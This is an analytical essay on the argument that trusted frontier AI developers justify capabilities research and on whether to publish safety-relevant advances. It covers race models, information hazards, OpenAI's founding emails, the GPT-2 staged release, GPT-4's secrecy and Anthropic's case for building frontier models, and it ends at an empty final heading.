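# Trust in AI Developers as a Defence of Capabilities Research, and Whether to Publish Safety-Relevant Advances

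## The argument from trust in developers and the decision to publish

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of these companies' founders and employees believe that sufficiently powerful AI could do enormous damage, including causing human extinction. One reason they and their supporters give for building it anyway is that someone will build it regardless, and it is better if that developer is careful.

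The trust argument defends capabilities research on the grounds that the developers likely to lead will act well with what they learn, which justifies helping them to learn it. Anyone who finds a way to make AI much more powerful also has to decide whom to tell, and people who trust the leading developers often expect those developers to keep the most dangerous findings to themselves.

### Capabilities research and safety research

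Capabilities research is work that mainly makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems do what people intend (alignment), or to limit the harm the systems can cause. The survey report *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reproduces a 2016 definition, which adds that safety research aims to reduce risk beyond what rising capability already achieves.

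The condition is hard to meet because a more capable model is in many respects better behaved. It makes fewer careless mistakes and follows instructions more closely. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that come along with a gain in safety. Its clearest example is training a model on human preferences. Researchers often present this as a way to instil human values, but users prefer a cleverer assistant, so the same training also improves summaries and computer code. Truthfulness is a mixed case because it involves both accuracy, which is a form of ability, and honesty, which is not.

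In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap by checking how closely the ranking of 26 chat models on various safety tests followed a single capabilities score. The score was the weighted combination of standard tests along which the models differed most, and it captured about 71% of the variation between them. Its correlation with MT-Bench, a conversation test then in common use as a measure of alignment with human preferences, was 78.7%. Ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, but a correlation with a combined score tends to be higher than one between two single tests, so the comparison somewhat overstates the overlap. The finding means that a rising safety score is weak evidence of safety research in the sense of the 2016 definition. It concerns what the tests measure, and does not establish that any given safety technique makes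 models more capable.

A dual-use result can be used both to protect and to harm, or advances both safety and capabilities. Because so many results are dual-use, a researcher's stated purpose does not determine whether they are doing safety or capabilities research.

### Four premises

The blogger Scott Alexander gave one of the clearest statements of the trust argument in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022). He asked why people who fear AI do not treat AI companies as environmental activists treat oil companies. He answered that shaming AI companies would hurt those most sensitive to shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give the lead to firms that cared less. He asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2040 or for Facebook to reach it in 2044. He admitted that he had made up the dates and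 that a thirty-year delay might change the answer.

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Powerful AI will come whether or not this person or company helps to build it.
2. The developers likely to lead will act well with it.
3. The work helps those developers more than it helps worse ones.
4. The benefit of having better developers in the lead exceeds the harm of powerful AI arriving sooner.

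The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway is a claim about counterfactual effect, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the claim in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She lists technologies of apparent economic value that people slowed or abandoned out of concern for safety or ethics, including human cloning, nuclear energy and trials of a strep A vaccine, which the US drug regulator banned from the 1970s to the 2000s. The list is good evidence that restraint happens, but weaker evidence that it will happen with AI, because several of the world's richest companies are competing to sell AI, which was never true of human cloning. Even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, its date may still be open, and a few extra years could matter a great deal to those trying to make it safe.

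Who gains from the work depends partly on who can get it and partly on who chooses to use it. The essay *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that safety methods are optional without regulation, so cautious companies adopt them and slow down while reckless ones do not and may get ahead. The argument rests on assumptions rather than data, but it shows that even safety research can fail to favour the developers it was meant for.

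Some people defend capabilities research without relying on trust in anyone. Kaj Sotala, in the 2022 post *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position*, argued that nobody can align a kind of system they have never seen, and that progress made now is likely to be slower, and so easier to learn from, than a sudden burst later. A commenter replied that this works only if research today makes the later stages more gradual. If it just brings the end date forward, safety researchers lose years without any benefit.

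Grace models the trade-off between leading and arriving sooner as a game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. This is an ordinary arms race, and building is always the better choice. Grace then supposes that any building at all carries some chance of destroying everything, which would cost each player ten units. If that chance is below 45%, building is still better whatever the rival does, and if it is above 90%, building is worse whatever the rival does. At 50%, the best move is to copy the rival. Grace made up the payoffs, so the thresholds are only illustrative, but the game shows that the same rivalry can reward racing or punish it, depending on a probability about which informed people disagree widely. Grace returned to the point in April 2026 in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that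 the sight of other cities dragging wooden horses through their gates is no reason to want the biggest horse in one's own square.

### Intentions, competence and keeping one's word

"Act well" covers three separate qualities: good intentions, the competence to carry them out, and the ability to keep one's word under race pressure, which is the incentive to cut precautions because a rival may develop the technology first. A developer could have the first two and still lack the third.

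Alexander's case is mostly about intentions. He expected OpenAI to try whatever safety measures existed, even if that took some extra time and money, and contrasted this with Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who had called warnings about extinction "irresponsible". Grace's answer is about competence, since it is futile for well-meaning designers to win if they cannot make the system safe enough to survive. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, makes a similar argument in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers at those companies. He reports that each American company claims to be the only one that will deploy the technology morally. At most one of these claims can be true, and Bengio thinks none of the companies is prepared to build the technology safely. He has an interest in persuading researchers to resign, because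 he runs a non-profit that hopes to hire them.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he says that many of his former colleagues want to do right by the world, but that competition still pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He adds that companies that agreed to hold back together would currently risk antitrust liability. If he is right, finding a company with better people solves less of the problem than Alexander supposed.

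We can judge developers' intentions partly from their statements and personal sacrifices, and their competence partly from tests and accidents. It is harder to judge whether they will keep a promise before keeping it becomes difficult. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has said that the best course near superintelligence might be to pause and analyse the systems in detail. One can believe that he means it and still doubt that a company with rivals close behind would pause.

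### The outsider who publishes and the employee who does not

An independent researcher who publishes a way of making AI more capable gives it to everyone who can read it. Trust in the leading developers does little to justify this, unless only they can afford to use the method. Another commenter on Sotala's post argued that published capability work adds to what anyone can use, and that private work has much less of this problem.

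The employee of a frontier developer is in the better position, because their results go first to a company they have chosen and may go nowhere else for some time. But they then depend entirely on that company's conduct. Benton writes that his colleagues feel torn between stopping, which would leave the work to less conscientious people, and continuing, which would risk taking part in enormous harm. The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, which advises against such jobs, argues that the thought "better me than the alternative" assumes the employee would add no more to capabilities than a replacement, would add more to safety, and has nothing better to do elsewhere. The essay also warns that a company may forbid staff to take important safety insights outside. Bengio acknowledges that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

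### What a researcher can disclose

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) coined the standard vocabulary for the dangers of publication. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A detailed blueprint for a bomb is a hazard, but so is the general idea of using fission to make one. Sometimes a capable imitator needs only a demonstration that something is possible. Drawing attention to facts already in print can also add to the danger, because it saves an adversary from having to search for them.

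Publication therefore comes in degrees. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, distinguish what a researcher releases from when they release it and to whom. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that insights, code and trained models each help different people. The table applies that idea to five levels of disclosure, each usually including the ones above it.

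| What the developer discloses | A rival developer | An attacker | A defender | An outside checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a result exists | Learns that the goal is reachable | Learns where to look | Gets a warning | Has a claim and no means of testing it |
| How strong it is | Can judge how much to invest | Can judge whether it is worth the trouble | Can judge the urgency | Can compare the claim with later events |
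| The method | Saves the search and can rebuild the result | Can use it, given skill and money | Can look for countermeasures | Can examine the reasoning and try to reproduce it |
| The code | Saves engineering time | Needs less skill | Can test defences sooner | Can rerun the work, if the computing is affordable |
| The trained model | Saves the cost of training | Needs neither the insight nor the training budget | Can build and test detectors on the real thing | Can test the model's behaviour directly |

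Shevlane and Dafoe observe that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to have made it. Who falls in this zone depends on how much is disclosed. A strong rival can write its own code from a good paper, so releasing the code mainly helps weaker groups, while the insight itself may be worth most to the strong rival. The trained model is a special case because its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, are files that anyone can copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that a developer that has released them cannot recall the copies or make sure that every copy receives a safety update.

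### For and against withholding

Withholding a result helps mainly by delaying attackers and careless rivals while defenders prepare. How much the delay helps depends on whether a defence exists. In computer security it often does. A researcher tells the software maker about a flaw, the maker writes a patch within weeks, and publication then does more good than harm. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that AI research is generally like this. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Withholding also helps less if attackers would soon have found the result themselves. More controversially, Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard the likelihood that some other group will publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole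 field to make, since otherwise every group can excuse publishing by saying that another group would. The same objection applies to the first premise of the trust argument, which also relies on the claim that "it will come anyway".

However, secrecy has drawbacks for science, safety and the distribution of power. It slows researchers who would have built on the result and hides flaws from outsiders who might have caught them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly argues that a wider pool of researchers can evaluate openly released models and test them for weaknesses, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that openness spreads the capacity to govern AI beyond a few countries and companies. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that developers will use the danger of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. This worry has some basis,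 since *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, observed that when AI researchers did withhold results, the reason was usually intellectual property. Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a developer is withholding a result for safety or to protect a trade secret. Bostrom warns that clumsy concealment can also backfire by alerting an adversary that there is something worth finding.

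Both questions involve the premise that the work helps good developers more than bad ones. Withholding results makes that premise more plausible, because a result kept inside a careful company does not strengthen a careless one. But it also deprives outsiders of evidence they need to tell which company is careful. Shevlane and Dafoe say one benefit of open research is that it gives the public some view of the projects under way inside companies. Benton thinks the public has largely lost that view, and writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. The problem is worst when a developer changes its policy after winning people's trust, as OpenAI did when it retreated from its early commitment to open publication.

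Partial disclosure eases the conflict somewhat. A developer can announce a result and how strong it is while withholding the method, or it can use managed access, giving sensitive material only to vetted people under agreed conditions. Brundage and colleagues proposed roughly this kind of sharing in 2018. Benton wants independent assessors to check companies' safety claims, and stricter reporting of accidents and near misses. Such arrangements let a company keep its methods private while disclosing its safety record, provided that the assessors see enough and are free to report what they find.

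## OpenAI's founding case and its retreat from open publication

OpenAI began with a short version of the trust argument. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of non-profit. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Both sides released them with a court case in mind, so the collection may leave out exchanges that suited neither.

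Altman gave no reason to think that a new group would be more careful than Google, but a month later he proposed a structure for one. Five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when it was unclear what "the good of the world" required, and researchers' pay would not depend on what they built. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Before the founders had settled on the name OpenAI, they were already planning to withhold some results.

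### A public promise and a private reservation

The founders stressed openness in public. In December 2015, Musk drafted a launch announcement that committed the company to spreading AI technology as broadly as possible, and Altman kept the phrase in his revision. According to the Fletcher School, OpenAI's original purpose was to make its findings public and royalty-free.

On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the released copy warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous. The message linked to an essay on Slate Star Codex, the blog of Scott Alexander, who later wrote the defence of careful AI companies discussed above. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour.

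Sutskever thought the worry depended on two conditions. The first was a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. The second was that a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one. If the basic recipe for powerful AI is public and making the result safe takes another year of work, a group that skips that year finishes first, and a hard takeoff leaves no time to fix its unsafe system. Open science therefore gives the most help to someone unscrupulous who has a great deal of hardware and lacks only the ideas.

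He did not dispute this, and replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

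The founders did not keep this reservation entirely secret. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a reply to a *Wired* fact checker saying that giving research away was best for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved the wording. Critics who accuse OpenAI of abandoning a founding principle are therefore only partly right. The founders always meant to become less open at some point, though people who joined or supported OpenAI because of its launch announcement could hardly have known that.

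### Which kinds of openness help

A year later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the first thorough treatment of the question, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He separates the problem of getting advanced AI to do what its designers intend from the problem of getting those who control it to use it for the common good. He then examines how each kind of openness affects both problems.

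| What a developer is open about | Bostrom's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Good in the near term, probably harmful close to advanced AI | Rivals draw level, so the leader cannot afford to pause |
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, provided they do not give away too much else | Outsiders can contribute, and can correct insiders' optimism |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
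| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to cut corners |

Open science does harm by narrowing the gaps between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, and more of them stay close to the front. Bostrom imagines a control mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can add the mechanism and still be first, but one with a month's lead would lose first place by trying. With enough competitors close behind, at least one will be willing to go ahead without the mechanism. A safety measure that makes a system run a hundred times slower creates the same problem.

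Bostrom also sees benefits in open science. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, which is what the founders most feared Google would do. It also invites outside criticism, which he suspects helps safety work more than capabilities research, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He tentatively concludes that the tighter race outweighs these benefits if the aim is to reduce the risk of extinction.

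He also considers Sutskever's plan to start open and close later. It might gain the early benefits of openness with little downside, since anything published long before advanced AI would have spread anyway. But a developer that keeps the option of closing cannot use openness to commit itself to sharing the benefits of AI, which was one of the main reasons to be open.

Open publication was also a problem for a company founded to beat Google, because when everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most hardware. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published to rebut Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever put OpenAI's stock in July 2017 at 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. On those numbers, publishing everything would have favoured Google.

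### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already turned the worry about racing into a mathematical model. The model is a useful test of the founding argument because all its teams fear a disaster equally.

Each of *n* teams has a capability that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and each chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

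A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Since dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, μ measures how much ability counts compared with skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Every team then chooses the same level of precaution, *s*, and wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster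 rises by ε. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full precaution if that figure exceeds 1, so teams take fewer precautions when there are more teams or more enmity.

If everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own precautions to *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. It will prefer to lose if its share of the leader's success, (1 − *e*)*s*, is at least *s* − Δ. The leader can therefore take precautions of at most Δ/*e* without being overtaken. When the two are almost equally capable, Δ is close to zero and so are the precautions.

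In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then have room to be careful, and the danger comes from weak teams that take risks. With μ set at 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
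| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When ability matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than to know only their own. When ability matters a lot and teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams lowers the danger, because a weak team is then unlikely to win.

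### What the model implies for OpenAI's founding

Altman proposed adding a team to the race. If two teams were already racing under full enmity, a third would raise the danger in every column of the table. The founders could answer that someone else would have started a third team anyway, which is the "AI is coming anyway" claim applied to one more competitor. They could also say that OpenAI would be more careful than the rest. But in the model, extra care lowers a team's score, so a team that is more careful than the equilibrium level makes another team more likely to win. Extra care helps only if the careful team is also well ahead, or if it changes how the others behave.

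OpenAI's one idea that might have changed how other developers behaved was to share the benefits of AI. Rivals have less to fear from losing to a developer that really does this, which lowers *e*. But the founders' own attitude to Google tended to raise it. In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. In 2017 Sutskever listed an overwhelming hardware advantage among the things OpenAI needed in order to build safe AI. Publishing the science would also have narrowed the range of capabilities among developers, which in the model means a smaller μ and a higher risk.

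These conclusions depend on the strong assumptions that teams choose their precautions only once, that the team with the best score is certain to win, that the winner takes everything, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. A reader in the discussion thread *AI arms race* objected that a laboratory's leaders might spend far more on safety once they believed their current work could be catastrophic. Another concluded that if fewer teams are safer, we should hope for a monopoly. Armstrong and colleagues do recommend encouraging teams to merge. But OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent any single developer from becoming dominant, and the model counts only accidents, so it omits the harm a monopolist might do on purpose.

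Later work supports parts of this account. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a repeated race game. An unsafe move brought faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players took the unsafe option when they were behind. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment tests the effect of competition but not the risk of a shared disaster.

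In 2025 OpenAI described something like the model's best response when it wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risks, called this a race to the bottom (Fortune, 2025). A company would also do this if it thought its own restraint would achieve nothing once a worse system had been released.

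### Whether rivals should know where they stand

The claim that information is dangerous has held up less well than the rest. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) kept the older model's basic structure for two competing states but dropped the assumption that the better performer always wins. They added a parameter for decisiveness, which is how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. When it is zero, luck decides the winner, and as it grows without limit, the model reduces to the older one.

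When competitors learn each other's capabilities, they relax if they are far apart, because the laggard cannot catch up and the leader need not hurry, but they cut corners to get ahead if they are close. The relaxing effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition only above a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a state otherwise equal to its rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of full precaution. Total ignorance, even of one's own capability, remains at least as safe as knowing only one's own, but no real developer can choose it.

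Emery-Xu, Park and Trager illustrate the cost of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted of missiles it did not have, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built up quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They use the launch of the satellite Sputnik to illustrate the opposite effect, in which a public demonstration by a close rival starts a race. They chose these cases to illustrate the mechanism, so the cases do not test it. In a summary for a general audience, they add that leading AI laboratories had long published their capabilities while still investing in safety, which the older model would not predict. They also warn readers against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

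Secrecy can also make it harder for developers to sustain a joint slowdown. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If disaster is likely enough, both can profit from slowing down together, but if they hide internal progress, a firm that cheats can build a long lead before the other finds out. Openness does not always help, though. In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), quicker detection can at first make things worse when firms only partly trust each other, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

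A warning about danger can also reveal progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that cannot alert defenders to a hazard without letting a competitor infer that it may be ahead. In the model, laboratories with the most valuable leads stay silent more often because they lose most from being chased. Very little disclosure can be enough to prompt others to start work. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

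All of these models after 2013 concern what developers know about their rivals' progress, whereas Sutskever's email was about sharing methods. A developer could reasonably publish its capabilities and keep its methods private. That combination is close to what Bostrom's analysis favours and to what OpenAI did in 2023.

### The Charter and GPT-2

OpenAI made the reservation official in its Charter of April 2018. It said that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This division is nearly the same as Bostrom's. OpenAI also said it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to have any influence, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

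Under another clause, if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. In the race model, this would remove a team and most of its enmity when both matter most. OpenAI dropped the clause from the principles it issued in 2026, according to *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed*.

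By 2018, computer scientists were arguing about whether to withhold any research. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, published that year, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University said researchers should publish potentially harmful work together with a discussion of ways to reduce the harm. Jack Clark of OpenAI thought that in rare cases they should not publish. He accepted that this would slow research but thought it was worth it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security suggested suppressing harmful findings that are difficult to discover but easy to reproduce.

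OpenAI tried the policy in February 2019 on GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, which could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would not release the full model because it worried that people could use it maliciously to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at large scale. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure, the computer-security practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before making it public.

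The experiment became a staged release as it went along. OpenAI began with a version 8% of the full model's size. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, a few months after first refusing to release the full model, and released a version about a quarter of the full size. In August it released a version with 774 million parameters, about half the total, and in November it released the complete model, with 1.5 billion. Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave selected research institutions access to study the full model.

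In its August findings, as summarised in *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI reported no malicious use of the versions then available. Partner researchers found that readers could judge GPT-2's output as credible as *New York Times* articles, and that detecting it was very difficult. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had reproduced the complete model, some of which had also chosen a staged release. By the time OpenAI published the last version, others had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its staged-release plan partly to give the field a test case, and that the full model would help people build detectors.

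The absence of misuse fits equally well with caution having worked and with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous. The five replications are more informative because they show that withholding the trained model delayed capable groups by about six months, though the delay may have been longer for people without the money or skill to train their own. By Scharre's criterion, GPT-2 was a poor candidate for withholding because the method was simple and OpenAI had described it.

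Opinion was divided at the time on whether OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model. Critics compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, an earlier tool for making fakes, which society had learned to live with. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. It argued that AI research could continue only if researchers considered how others would misuse their models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the teaching organisation fast.ai, set out the case for release because its author thought that side had received too little careful attention, but it did not reach a verdict.

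### GPT-4 and the two reasons for secrecy

OpenAI had withheld the GPT-2 model but published its method, whereas in March 2023 it withheld both for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave test results and a long account of risks, but nothing about the model's size, design, hardware, training data or training method. It cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as the reasons. Sutskever told *The Verge* that month that competition was the more pressing reason for now and that safety would become more important later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work openly, a harsher judgement than in his 2016 email, which had called sharing everything the right strategy for the early years.

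OpenAI also had a growing commercial reason to publish less. In early 2017 it concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing power, and by that summer its leaders and Musk agreed that the next step was to create a for-profit company. OpenAI did so in March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2. It capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested a first $1 billion. Investors who expect a return have an interest in keeping valuable methods from competitors. In its Charter, written between the 2017 agreement and the company's creation, OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less.

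Openness had also served OpenAI's interests. Bostrom observes that the best young researchers want to publish to build their reputations, so a laboratory that lets them can hire better people. Sutskever had given recruitment as the reason to share research. OpenAI was open when it most needed staff and became closed once it had a product to protect. One would expect this both from a company with no interest in safety and from one following Sutskever's plan exactly.

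Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4 helps to separate OpenAI's safety motives from its commercial ones. A swindler or propagandist needs the model itself and has little use for the details of how it was built. OpenAI kept the full GPT-2 from the public while it looked for misuse and then gave it away, which a company protecting an asset would not have done. It sold the public access to GPT-4 but kept the details of how it was built from everyone, so preventing misuse cannot explain why it hid them. The remaining safety reason, given in Sutskever's email and Bostrom's article, is that publishing a method helps careless rivals catch up. But a business would want to hide the same information from the same rivals for commercial reasons.

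## Anthropic's case for building frontier models

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several of them had led the training of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. OpenAI's founders had argued mainly that someone other than Google should build AI first. Anthropic's founders added that nobody can learn to make powerful AI safe without powerful AI to study, and that at least one cautious company therefore has to keep up with the leaders.

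### Why safety research might need the largest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons for studying frontier models. The most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to know how each method's effects change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, showing this convincingly will require having such a model. Anthropic adds that paying to use another company's model is not enough, because researchers need the model itself to examine its inner workings or alter its training.

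These are good reasons for safety researchers to have full access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for a new company to build and sell the models, since an existing developer or a government could in principle provide the same access. Anthropic answers that research alone is not enough, and that somebody has to practise putting new safety methods into real products quickly.

Anthropic admitted that its work might hasten the arrival of dangerous systems. It said it generally did not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. It also trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. As with GPT-2, holding back a finished product is better evidence of restraint than keeping methods private.

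Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make AI safe. If existing methods proved nearly sufficient, the company would help spread the benefits of AI. If the problem proved unsolvable, its job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. It warned that signs of an unsolvable problem might be sudden and hard to spot. It said it should therefore assume the problem might be unsolvable until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, a standard to which critics later held the company.

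The independent researcher Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, objected that the document never discusses incentives. He thought the founders, funders and staff would all have strong reasons to go faster, and that Anthropic should explain why they would resist those incentives. He also found nothing on whether other companies would take notice of Anthropic's safety work.

### Rivals who do not want to slow down

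Holden Karnofsky answered the second of these objections at length in July 2025, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and joined Anthropic in early 2025 to work on its plans for advanced AI. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

Karnofsky thinks too many of the people in charge of AI development do not want to slow down. Some do not believe in the risks, and others may be content to gamble. If Anthropic withdrew, he thinks, its rivals would be pleased to have one fewer competitor and would find it easier to hire. Even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he would expect progress to slow only slightly. He thinks people who consider his job unethical mistake the race for a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the developers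 would like everyone to slow down but each gains by speeding up. He agrees that if they were right, racing would be wrong in the way that littering is wrong.

This is also a reply to Shevlane and Dafoe, who wanted researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Karnofsky argues that the question matters only if others in the field reason similarly, so that one person's choice is a guide to theirs. He thinks he could infer almost nothing from his own restraint about what Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg would do.

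Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that the prisoner's dilemma might once have been a fair description, because in 2019 and 2021 there were only two or three leading companies, and their heads were more worried about AI than those of most of today's competitors. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought restraint would have slowed progress more then, though only moderately, but that the extra time would have been less useful because few people would have used it well. He now thinks a slowdown would be valuable. These concessions make his case stronger for staying in the race than for joining it in 2021. They also mean that any acceleration Anthropic causes does more harm now than it did then.

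Karnofsky sees three ways for a company at the frontier to reduce risk. It can make safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. Anthropic hopes they will copy its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. The company can also attract good staff by being responsible, so that its rivals have to become more responsible to compete for them. And it can tell the world what powerful models do. All three depend on keeping the "safety tax", the cost of precautions, low enough for the company to stay competitive. A few years earlier he had not been sure that any company could do this, and he called it "a very strong possibility" that tougher competition would eventually leave Anthropic with no resources to spare for precautions.

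He does not ask anyone to trust the company. He says people who rely on one pledge or one governance arrangement are likely to be disappointed, and that they should either judge a company by everything it has done or trust no company at all. He would not name a capability level at which he would stop. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he personally would want no part in it. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause would achieve, and whether the public would take it as a serious warning or laugh at it.

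### Joining a company without an adequate plan

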